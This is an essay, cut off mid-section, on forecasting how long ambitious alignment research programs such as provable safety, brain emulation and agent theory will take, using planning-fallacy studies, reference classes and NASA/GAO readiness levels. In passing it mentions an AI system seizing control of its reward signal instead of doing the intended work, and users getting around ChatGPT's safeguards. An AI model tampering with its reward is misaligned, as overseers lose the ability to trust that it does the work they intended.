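# Schedule overruns in ambitious research programs, and how to estimate how long alignment moonshots take

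## What has to be estimated, and the concepts needed

An alignment moonshot is a research program that would greatly help make advanced AI safe if it worked, but that needs years of new science first and may fail. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, and to stay safe as they grow more capable. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) similarly defines the aim as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values.

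Alignment is an open problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still lists better alignment methods among its priorities. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives two technical reasons why alignment is difficult. Developers have to specify what a system should do, and their specification tends to differ from what they meant. Even with a correct specification, a system can learn the wrong thing in training, such as seizing control of the reward signal instead of doing the work that earns it.

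Much alignment research tries to improve the kinds of AI system that companies already build, whereas moonshots must first develop science that does not yet exist. The main cases here are provable safety, whole brain emulation and agent theory, which would produce quite different things if they succeeded.

### Three kinds of moonshot

A provable-safety program aims to deploy AI only with a checked proof that the risk of specified harms stays below a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the task into three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the sensors and the other drivers, the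 specification would rule out collisions, and the proof would put an upper limit on the probability of a collision.

Such a program would provide assurance that testing cannot, because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The proof's weak point is the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps guarantees safety in the real world with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and n at 1,000 steps, that is about 37%. A flawless proof about a mediocre model would provide little assurance, so the science of modelling the world is as much a part of the program as the proving.

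A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's function from its scanned structure. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists three capabilities needed to build one. Researchers must record the activity of neurons in a living brain. They must map the physical structure of a preserved brain, which usually means cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging every slice. Then they must build a running model from both sets of data and connect it to a simulated or robotic body. The resulting wiring map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each connection acts or how readily each cell fires, so it is not enough alone.

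Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causal processes inside the brain, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The hope for alignment is that an AI system whose architecture mirrors our own may be easier to align with human values. They mention this hope last, after basic neuroscience and faster testing of treatments, and say only that it could "potentially" help.

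Agent theory, also called agent foundations, is mathematical research into what goals, beliefs and decisions are in any agent, human or machine. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) defines agent foundations as "formal theories of agency and decision-making". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the central puzzle with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, sees it only through a screen, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Existing theory describes agents like him fairly well. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can improve or damage herself.

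A common way for Emmy to evaluate an action A is to calculate the probability of a good outcome B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). But if she knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't do A, both numbers are zero and the result is undefined, even though she needs it to decide.

Agent theory would produce understanding, not a device. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to science rather than engineering, with researchers collecting insights until the alignment problem becomes "more manageable". They usually decline to link a particular puzzle directly to a particular failure of an AI system. Because the goal of understanding has no obvious last step, agent theory is the hardest of the three to put a date on.

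### Why anyone needs a duration

The value of a result depends on when it arrives. A way to prove AI systems safe might be worth a great deal in 8 years but very little in 30, if developers deployed the systems without it long before then. A funder choosing between programs, or a researcher committing a career to one, relies on an assumption about how long the work will take, even if nobody writes down an estimate.

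Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, shows why the estimated duration matters. It considers three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that strategies that take a long time to produce results are most valuable in the later ones. If a funder treats those years as deadlines for a program that starts at the end of 2026, an 8-year program would meet the 2035 and 2045 deadlines, a 15-year program would meet only the 2045 deadline, and a 30-year program would miss all three.

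*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues in reply that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is useful, because people could hand it to AIs capable of doing the research once those exist. Without such an agenda, they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. The argument seems right, and it means that a late program can still have value. But anyone who needs the finished result still has to estimate when it will come.

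Estimating how long an alignment moonshot will take does not require a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Readers can compare the estimate with their own view of when that will happen.

### Overrun ratio, inside view and outside view

The overrun ratio is a project's actual duration divided by its planned duration. If a family plans six weeks for a new kitchen and it takes fifteen, the overrun ratio is 15 / 6 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the project finished on time.

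The ratio depends on which plan is used. If the builder promises in week six to finish in week twelve, the same kitchen has a ratio of only 1.25 against the revised plan. For an unfinished project, we can know only the minimum ratio. A kitchen that was planned to take six weeks and is still unfinished after twelve has a ratio of at least 2.

An inside view is an estimate based on the steps of the project at hand, and an outside view is one based on how long comparable projects took. In an example from the entry *Inside Outside View* on the forum LessWrong, someone thinks they can do 20% of a task per day, so their inside view is that it will take five days. But they have always finished just before the deadline, which is 30 days away, so their outside view is about 30 days. If the outside view is correct, the overrun ratio of the inside view will be about 6.

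The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the distinction. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traced overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. The resulting error is called the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own project will go faster than similar past projects did.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a case from Kahneman's life. Kahneman belonged to a team that was writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members wrote down estimates of how long the job would take, which ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He said that about 40% had given up, and that he could not recall any of the others finishing in under seven years or taking more than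 ten. He already had this information when he made his own estimate but had not used it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, an overrun ratio of 3.2 to 5.3, depending on which member's estimate is used.

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. As Flyvbjerg describes it, the forecaster picks a set of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The set must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Flyvbjerg concedes that this is harder when a project relies on new and unfamiliar technology, but he adds that most projects use well-known methods, even if they are new to the people running them. Alignment moonshots are among the exceptions. For example, there is no large set of completed brain emulations to use as a reference class. The outside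 view is still useful for moonshots, but it has to draw on projects that only partly resemble them, so its estimates will be rough.

### Why the answer has to be a distribution

An estimate such as "12 years" leaves out most of what a funder wants to know. It could mean the most likely duration, the average one, or the one the program has an even chance of beating. For research, these can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical program might have ten equally likely outcomes, taking 6, 8, 8, 8, 11, 11, 14, 20, 34 and 60 years.

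| Measure | Years | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely duration | 8 | The commonest single outcome |
| P50, or median | 11 | At least an even chance of having finished by then |
| Mean | 18 | The sum of all ten durations, divided by ten |
| P80 | 20 | An 80% chance of having finished by then |

P50 and P80 are the dates by which a project has a 50% and an 80% chance of being finished. In this example, a planner who gives the most likely duration will say 8 years, and the program will take longer than that six times out of ten, even if the planner is unbiased and honest. A funder who wants to be 80% sure the program will finish in time has to allow 20 years, which is two and a half times the planner's figure and nearly twice the P50.

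The invented numbers have a lopsided shape for a reason that also applies to real programs. Good luck can save a program only so many years, whereas a failed approach can add decades. Flyvbjerg reports a related pattern for transport projects, where the average forecasting error is well away from zero and the distribution of errors is not bell-shaped. If forecasters made only honest random mistakes, their errors would form something like a bell curve around zero.

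Some distributions have a fat tail, which means that extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average. In the example, the two slowest cases account for 94 of the 180 total years. If the slowest took 120 years instead of 60, the mean would rise from 18 to 24, but P50 and P80 would not change. An average from a handful of past projects may therefore be unreliable, because one more extreme overrun could change it a lot.

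Some programs never finish. If the slowest of the ten programs had failed, the mean duration would have no finite value, but P50 would still be 11 years and P80 still 20. If more than 20% of programs fail, P80 has no finite value either. Of the teams the curriculum expert remembered, 60% eventually finished, so a similar new team has a P50 between seven and ten years and no P80. An estimate for a moonshot therefore needs both the chance that the program ever succeeds and the spread of durations if it does.

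### The order of the estimate

Each step below relies on the ones before it.

1. **Define the end.** Write down a maturity milestone, meaning the stated, checkable result at which the program counts as finished. Otherwise one person can say 10 years and another 40, and both can be right about different things.
2. **Correct the proponents' date.** A published schedule usually comes from people who believe in the program and need money for it. Outsiders may also have noticed that program, and not a rival, precisely because its schedule looked good.
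3. **Compare.** Collect the durations and overrun ratios of projects that resemble the program, including those that people abandoned, and then look at the record of its own field.
4. **Adjust for help from AI.** Past projects mostly ran without such help, so this comes after the comparison. What matters is how much of the remaining work consists of serial bottlenecks, steps that must wait for an earlier one and that extra workers or computers cannot shorten.
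5. **Combine.** Merge the results into one distribution, with a P50, a P80 if there is one, and a probability that the program never reaches its milestone.
6. **Update.** Revise the distribution as intermediate dates pass. If a program promised its first result in year 3 and produced it in year 6, the only part of the schedule that anyone can check has an overrun ratio of 2.

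## First step: deciding what counts as finished

Two people who disagree about how long a moonshot will take may be disagreeing about what it has to produce. One who says brain emulation is 5 years away may mean a worm with 300 neurons, while one who says 60 may mean a human with 86 billion. Even the Human Genome Project, which is finished, has two completion dates, 2003 and 2022, depending on how complete the genome has to be.

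Even after a project names the animal it will emulate, people can disagree about what counts as finished. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of the worm *C. elegans*, with a simulated body, reproduce its basic behaviors. Someone who wants only wormlike behavior could call that finished. But an emulation also has to reproduce what happens inside the worm, and nobody can fully check whether the simulations do that, because researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons individually.

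### How NASA and its auditors measure readiness

Engineers have a standard scale of technology readiness levels for rating how mature a technology is. NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised a version with seven levels in 1974, and the agency adopted the present nine in the 1990s. A technology's level depends on what developers have demonstrated and where. The definitions below simplify those in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

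| Level | What the developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, in a peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | A possible application, still speculative |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function |
| 4 | A rough version that works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A better version that works in simulated operating conditions |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype that works in a relevant environment |
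| 7 | A prototype that works in the real operating environment |
| 8 | The final product, which has passed its tests |
| 9 | The final product, in successful use on a real mission |

For a satellite part, a vacuum chamber might be a relevant environment, while the operational environment is space. In NASA's own table, the title for level 6 mentions an "operational" environment, but the description beside it requires only a "relevant" one, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same prototype had reached that level.

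The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for the US Congress. Since the late 1990s it has urged agencies to prove their critical technologies in the intended environment before they commit to developing a product. A technology is critical if it is new, or used in a new way, and the product cannot meet its requirements without it. The reason is that people can schedule the assembly of working parts but can only guess how long it will take to invent one, and GAO has found that such guesses are often too optimistic.

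NASA partly follows this advice. It waits until around the end of preliminary design to set a project's official launch date, and auditors check whether the critical technologies have reached level 6 by then. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024) found that nine of the 11 projects with critical technologies had met that standard.

The US military does it less consistently. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 40 programs joined a five-year fast track between 2018 and 2025, and 18 of them joined with technologies at level 6 or lower, some at level 3 or 4. Eight programs are still on the track, and seven of them still have immature technologies. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. Future Combat Systems, an earlier Army program, still had 42 immature technologies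 out of 44 critical ones halfway through its schedule, according to Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016). The government later cancelled it.

These cases fit GAO's advice but do not show how large the effect is, since an upgraded fighter is an easier project in other ways too. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, modelled the link between technology readiness and schedule slippage statistically. Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, re-examined a sample of theirs that contained only 28 NASA programs, too few to give a precise correction for other projects.

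A program at readiness level 6 of 9 has not done two-thirds of the work. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) quotes a warning from GAO's auditors that a single level can take several years and that advancing gets harder near the top. GAO also says that a readiness assessment does not measure whether a program can meet its schedule.

Human brain emulation and a proof that limits the harm from a highly capable AI are both probably at level 2, since people have described these applications but they remain speculative. Much of agent theory has not reached level 1 in the engineering sense, because nobody yet knows what the technology would be. By GAO's standard, no one should commit to a completion date for any of them. A funder still needs an estimate, but should treat any published date for the final goal as a guess about inventions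 that haven't been made yet, however detailed the plan.

### Milestones for provable safety

Each program needs its own ladder of milestones, because "a prototype in the operating environment" means little for a theorem or a brain.

The easiest milestone for provable safety is a proof about a toy system, such as a proof that a simulated robot on a small grid never enters a forbidden square. The world model can be perfect because the researchers wrote the simulation's rules.

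A verified software component is harder, but programmers have already built some. One is the seL4 microkernel, a small program at the core of an operating system. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann cites it in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a provable-safety programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

For a physical control system, the proof also depends on a model of the physical world. One of Ammann's examples is a neural network that controls a power grid. Proving directly that the network keeps the grid stable may be infeasible, so the plan is to have AI systems search for certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check.

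The hardest milestone is a proven upper limit on the harm that a highly capable AI could cause. The proof would need a world model that covers everything the AI might affect, including people. The result would also be hard to test. GAO accepts satellite technology as mature at readiness level 6 instead of 7 because realistic tests in space are so difficult. A realistic test of whether a highly capable AI causes a catastrophe would also be dangerous, because the test itself could cause one.

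Ammann separates two kinds of progress that a single measure can hide. Scope is the range of systems that researchers can model and verify, and scale is how close the verified work gets to real use. A team that goes from verifying one component to verifying a whole codebase has made progress on scale, but it may be no closer to modeling and verifying a power grid.

ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027. It defines success narrowly, as credible demonstrations on systems that matter and the tools that make them possible. It could achieve this on time while nobody can yet put a limit on the harm a highly capable AI could do. Provable safety could therefore be finished in 2027 or decades from now, depending on which goal is meant.

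### Milestones for emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues require a brain emulation, at minimum, to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, represent the different cell types, model each neuron as at least a single point, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. They count a brain as whole if the work covers at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. The table shows the closest results they found for four milestones.

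| Milestone | Neurons | Closest results by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Complete wiring maps; simulations of basic behaviors |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete wiring map; a whole-brain model that predicts some neural responses |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Wiring of 1 mm³, out of a brain of 420 to 460 mm³ |
| Generic human | About 86 billion | Wiring of about 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain |

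The fly has nearly 500 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse has 500 times as many as the fly, and a human has over 1,200 times as many as the mouse. Most of the increase in size would therefore remain after success with a fly.

The slowest capability also determines how far a program has come. GAO rates a weapon with several critical technologies by the least mature one. Researchers have finished mapping the fly's wiring, but they have not recorded whole-brain activity in any animal to the 95% standard. Someone who looks only at wiring maps will think fly emulation is closer than it is.

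Emulating a particular person is a further milestone beyond emulating a generic human brain. Researchers could fill gaps in a generic brain with typical values from many people, but an emulation of a particular person would need that person's own connections and their strengths. The emulated person would also have to be able to learn. None of the five minimum criteria requires this, so an emulation could meet them all and be unable to remember a conversation it had just had. Forecasters should specify whether "human brain emulation" means a generic brain or a particular person, and whether the emulation must be able to learn.

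### Milestones for agent theory

In agent theory, the milestones mark an idea's progress from puzzle to use. Emmy's puzzle, for example, is that she cannot evaluate an action she is certain she won't take, because the formula divides zero by zero.

The first milestone is a precise question. Researchers might start with "Is there a rule that gives every action a defined value and agrees with the usual formula whenever that formula works?" But a useless rule could satisfy this by assigning zero to every action the formula can't handle. Researchers would have to add conditions that exclude such answers, and finding the right conditions may take longer than the proof.

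The next milestone is a theorem, which might show that a suitable rule exists or that none can exist. Forecasters have to specify whether a proof of impossibility counts as reaching the milestone, since it would answer the question but end that route to an algorithm.

A theorem can assume an agent with unlimited computing, but an algorithm must calculate the values with a realistic amount. For use in a real system, developers would also have to apply the algorithm and show that it improves the system's behavior on some stated measure.

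The date a theorem is proved is weak evidence of when agent theory will help anyone build a safer AI, because a theorem can be correct and never lead to an algorithm. Theorems are tempting milestones because outsiders can check them more easily than almost any other research result.

### Conditions on a date

A completion date also depends on things outside the research, such as funding. The 1976 US plan for fusion power gave different dates for different budgets, but few schedules state such assumptions explicitly.

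Recent events at NASA show how much funding and staff can matter. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports that the agency lost about 4,000 employees in 2025, nearly 22% of its civil servants, and that 25 of its 36 major projects were affected. The president's budget for 2026 proposed cancelling 19 of the 36, although Congress largely maintained NASA's funding. A forecaster who understood every technical risk could still have missed all of this. Small fields such as brain emulation are more exposed to such changes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

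Access to computing matters most for emulation. A simulation on the scale of a human brain would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, roughly a thousand times as much as a mouse brain simulation, and about 10 quintillion operations per second. Anyone estimating a date for human emulation should state whether they assume the program has a machine like that.

A research team can finish a method that AI developers never use. Ammann points out that a proof is only as valuable as the willingness of others to act on it. Adoption depends on cost, competition and law, so it is better to estimate it separately from the research.

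Two people can give different forecasts without disagreeing if only one of them assumes that a condition will hold. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of finishing by 2036 if its funding continues and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If funding has a 60% chance of continuing, the overall chance of finishing by then is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. A proponent who says 50% and a skeptic who says 32% may agree on all of these estimates, with the proponent simply assuming that funding continues.

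### Rewriting "solved in ten years"

Suppose someone claims in late 2026 that provable safety will be "solved in ten years". No outsider could ever judge this false, because the speaker can decide afterward what "solved" meant. A version that can be judged might read as follows, with invented figures:

> By December 31, 2036, a team will have published a machine-checked proof that a neural network controlling a working power grid with at least 10,000 customers has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a blackout, given a published model of the grid. The network will also have run the grid for 12 months, with the grid staying within the model's limits throughout. Three engineers, named in advance and with no stake in the program, will decide by majority vote whether this happened, by June 30, 2037. The forecast is void if the funder pays less than £20 million a year for reasons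 unrelated to the program's progress.

The speaker might object that they meant a highly capable AI, not a power grid. That clarification would be useful, and they could then give a date for the AI too.

The forecast requires a year of operation to test whether the real grid behaves as the model assumes, because the proof depends on that model. A year without a blackout could not confirm the 1 in 1,000 figure, since a network with a 1 in 10 chance of causing one would also get through the year 90% of the time.

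The funding condition is narrow because funders often cut programs for going badly. GAO describes three weapon programs that were terminated or awaiting termination after more than seven, five and 13 years of development, and attributes this to long delays from problems the programs could not overcome. If forecasters voided every program that lost its funding, they would drop many of the worst failures from the record.

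The forecast also describes a result, not a project's name, because a name can be reassigned. GAO reports that NASA added a flight to its Moon program in February 2026 and called it Artemis III, so the first landing is now due on Artemis IV. Anyone who had used "Artemis III" to mean the landing would now be following the wrong flight.

### How a late program can look punctual

A late program can get back on schedule by setting later dates. NASA's experimental supersonic aircraft, the Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, first flew in October 2025, one year after its revised date but more than three and a half years after its original one. NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA built with India, launched nine months after its revised date and more than two and a half years after its original one.

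A change in the goal itself is harder to notice. NASA has been developing electric thrusters that need a three-and-a-half-year life test, and the project team expected to miss even its revised date. NASA then planned to use the thrusters on a different spacecraft, where they would need to run for fewer hours. According to GAO, officials expect the easier requirement to reduce the delay, although it does not speed up the original test.

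Suppose an emulation program starts in 2026, and its leaders promise to emulate a whole mouse brain by 2036. In 2033 they narrow the goal to the mouse's visual cortex, which they finish in 2036, and they report an overrun ratio of 1. If another team emulates the whole mouse brain in 2051, the ratio for the original goal is 25 / 10 = 2.5. The leaders may have had good reasons to narrow the goal, as ARIA may have had when it changed its programme's aims midway. But anyone who uses such a program to predict the next one should measure it against its original milestone, and record the narrower goal as a separate project with its own start date.

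A final date that hasn't moved is weak evidence that a program is on time. In its latest review of weapon programs, GAO found that two had officially postponed delivery by about a year or more, while eight others had postponed tests or reviews that have to come before delivery. GAO expects more delivery dates to slip. The average time to delivery, just over 12 years, excludes six programs with no current delivery date.

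## Why people underestimate the time their own projects take

A clear milestone can still have an unrealistic date. Even honest planners tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, an error Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, usually cited in its 1979 version). They noted that the error often persists even when planners are penalized for it.

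Their explanation was that planners take the inside view, as the expert on Kahneman's curriculum team did. Adding a margin for delays seldom fixes the problem, because people start from the optimistic figure and adjust it too little.

Kahneman and Tversky recognized that some questions have almost no useful history, such as when leukemia would be cured. Predicting when a brain will be emulated is similar. For projects that are hard to compare, they suggested asking by what percentage such projects exceed their plans, since planners may make the same mistakes even if their projects are technically unrelated.

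### How far off the predictions were

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students in Canada who were finishing their honors theses. Each student predicted when they would submit their thesis, and also gave one date for the best possible case and another for the worst. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
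|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times as long as their best guesses. The true ratio is probably higher, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. The ratio also covers only the time remaining after the phone call, so the students underestimated even when they were close to finishing.

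Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. If moonshots behave the same way, a program that promises a result in 10 years will probably finish before one that promises it in 30, even if both are late.

The same three psychologists later asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing their own projects. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, describe a similar result for students writing software. The students gave ranges that should have contained the actual time in 98% of cases, but did so in only 57%.

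In both the thesis study and the later one, slightly fewer than half of the students finished by the date they had treated as the worst case or as nearly certain. A funder should therefore consider treating a team's "conservative" date as the P50 rather than the P80 or later.

Other researchers have found the same bias many times. *Backward planning*, a paper on how the order of planning affects predictions, lists studies of it in personal, academic and work tasks. Students in Japan expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They also told researchers that they usually finished such work one day before the deadline.

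### Competing explanations

Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while estimating when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, while only 3% were about problems that might come up and 7% were about past projects. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, although spoken thoughts are an imperfect guide to what drives a prediction. For example, the students seldom mentioned their deadlines, yet their predictions followed the deadlines closely.

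In an experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students made more realistic predictions when they applied their past experience to the current task, but not when they only recalled it. The 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Those who got no reminder of the past predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to their deadlines they usually finished, then predicted 5.3 days, which was no more realistic. A third group also described a plausible way this assignment could end up finished at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

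The third group's predictions were right on average, but the typical student was still off by about two days. Some students had become too pessimistic, and they balanced out the ones who were still too optimistic. Correcting a moonshot's date could likewise remove the bias without making the date precise.

Reminders may fail because people dismiss their past delays as exceptions. Students who finished the tutorial late rated the cause as more temporary, and more specific to that assignment, than students who finished on time. Buehler and colleagues concede that the late students may have been right, since people with stable lives may finish on time more often. But the excuse is tempting even when it is bad. A lab whose last project was late because a microscope broke can truthfully say that the microscope now works, and its next project can still be late for another reason.

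In 2005 Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed a different explanation, that people do use the past but remember it as shorter than it was. Roy and Christenfeld (2007) found in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* that people made similar errors about past and future durations, and that they stopped underestimating when the task was new to them. Leaders of a moonshot may still underestimate, because they will draw on memories of earlier research, and because a task that is new to one person is very different from a task that nobody has ever done.

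Misremembering is easy to correct. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told people how long a task had actually taken them or others before asking them to predict its duration. This improved accuracy in all three experiments, whereas recalling the past without records had done little for Buehler's students. Someone comparing moonshots with earlier projects should therefore look up the dates rather than ask veterans how long those projects took.

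Planners may also overlook some of the steps. Kruger and Evans found in 2004 that people give longer estimates when they first list what a task involves. In one experiment, people underestimated the time for two tasks by an average of 13% and 26% when they predicted each task as a whole, but by 0% and 8% when they added up predictions for its parts. The method is not reliable, because in a study of software development, listing the parts made estimates longer but less accurate. It also works least well for the parts of a moonshot that most need it, since nobody can list a step that depends on an undiscovered theory.

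The students seem to have believed their optimistic predictions. To check whether they only wanted to look efficient, Buehler and colleagues told some of them that the study would compare their predictions with the results. These students were just as optimistic as the others, and on average students were about 70% to 74% sure of meeting their dates. But a different experiment found no optimism when people predicted anonymously, so the wish to impress may still play a part. That wish is likely to matter more for program leaders, who need funding, than for students who need course credit.

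Wanting to be fast can also distort an honest prediction. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which some participants could earn money by being among the quickest to fold a piece of origami. These participants predicted shorter times than unpaid participants did but took about as long. Researchers who think their work is urgent may likewise overestimate how much they can speed it up.

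### What observers predict

If involvement in a project causes the optimism, outsiders should be less optimistic. Buehler and colleagues gave a new group of students information about participants in the tutorial experiment who had received no reminder, including their deadlines and predictions. The observers expected the participants to take 8.5 days on average, while the participants had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8.

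Nearly half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2% of the people doing the task, and observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. But neither group was significantly more accurate. On average, observers predicted completion 1.7 days too late and the people doing the task predicted it 1.3 days too early. Even observers who saw the person's plans but not their past record predicted 8.0 days, so observers seem to have been skeptical of other people's plans in general.

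*Planning Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took. It warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" but adds, "This answer is true." This is good advice if the outsider has a record to consult, but the experiment does not support relying on outsiders in general. The tutorial students would also have been too pessimistic if they had relied on their memory of finishing about a day before deadlines. Estimates of how long a moonshot will take therefore need evidence, whether they come from skeptics or proponents.

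### How fair estimates can add up to a bad schedule

A schedule can be too short even if the planner is right about every step. Suppose a program has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a building that is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one is substantial, and people intuitively underestimate it.

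If the steps follow one another, finishing one early may make up for finishing another late, so the program's chance of being on time can be better than 33%. This doesn't work for steps that run in parallel, because the next step can't start until the slowest of them is done. For example, an emulation team might record brain activity, map the brain and develop modelling software at the same time, and need all three before it can build the emulation. If each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that the team can start building on time is 0.8³, or about 51%.

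The steps of a real program are rarely independent, since a funding cut or a mistaken theory could delay all of them. Because delays tend to occur together, all five steps are more likely to be on time than if they were independent, although the chance is never above 80%. Very long overruns also become more likely.

Adding up the steps creates another problem. Planners often estimate the most likely duration of each step and add these figures together, but the durations of steps, like those of whole programs, are usually lopsided. Suppose each of five consecutive steps has the following invented probabilities:

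| Duration of a step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% |
| 2 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 20% |
| 9 years | 10% |

If a project has five consecutive steps, and each most likely takes 2 years, a planner who adds up these durations will promise the result in 10 years. But if each step has a 20% chance of taking 1 year, a 50% chance of taking 2, a 20% chance of taking 4 and a 10% chance of taking 9, the average is 2.9 years per step, or 14.5 years in total. If the steps' durations are independent, the chance of finishing within 10 years is only about 25%.

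Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a computing project with 443 recorded tasks. The planners overestimated 215 tasks and underestimated 196, yet the project took 3,130 hours instead of the planned 2,723, or 15% more. This can happen because a task planned at 30 hours can easily run 100 hours over but can't finish more than 30 hours early.

Listing a project's steps helps planners remember work they would have left out. But adding up the most likely duration of each step still makes the total too short, an error that is hard to notice in a detailed schedule. The remedy is to add the average durations instead, though in research, fat tails make those averages hard to estimate.

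### Where the bias shrinks or reverses

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed research on how people predict the time work will take in *From Origami to Software Development* (2012). According to their later book, they found no general tendency to underestimate or overestimate. People often overestimated small tasks, and the expected optimism appeared only in software projects of at least 100 work hours, where the median overrun was about 20%. They add that laboratory tasks leave little room for unexpected obstacles, and that people are more likely to start a real project if they have underestimated it.

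Task length affects estimates even when tasks take only minutes. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate those under 2 minutes and underestimate the longer ones. Estimates also depend on the consequences of being wrong. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that waiters exaggerate how long customers will wait for a table, because customers who wait longer than promised get angry.

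Part of the disagreement between the review and Buehler's experiments comes from what they measured. The review was mainly about hours of work, while participants in the experiments predicted a completion date. A student could correctly predict that the tutorial would take an hour and still be wrong about which day they would do it. Similarly, a research team can estimate the person-years correctly and miss the date because it couldn't hire anyone for the first two years. The date is what matters for moonshots, so the reassuring results about working hours are only partly relevant.

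There is less evidence about professional researchers. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that scientists are "notoriously prone" to underestimating how long their projects will take, but they gave no figures. Of Buehler's subjects, the thesis students are the most like professional researchers because they were predicting their own research, but they were undergraduates with only weeks of work left. Multiplying a moonshot's schedule by their ratio of 1.6 would be a mistake.

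Errors may be larger in research. The thesis had no external deadline, and students missed their best guesses by about three weeks on average. In the tutorial experiment, and in another where almost every student had a deadline, the average error was only about a day. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but deadlines clearly influenced when students finished. A student can meet a deadline by handing in a weak essay, but a researcher can't finish a proof on time by leaving out a step.

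## How selection and incentives shorten the schedules that outsiders see

A published schedule can be too short even if its authors have avoided the planning fallacy, the mistake of underestimating how long their own work will take. Outsiders mostly hear from people who expect to succeed, and funders tend to choose the plans that promise results soonest. Some planners understate the time on purpose.

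### Who starts a program

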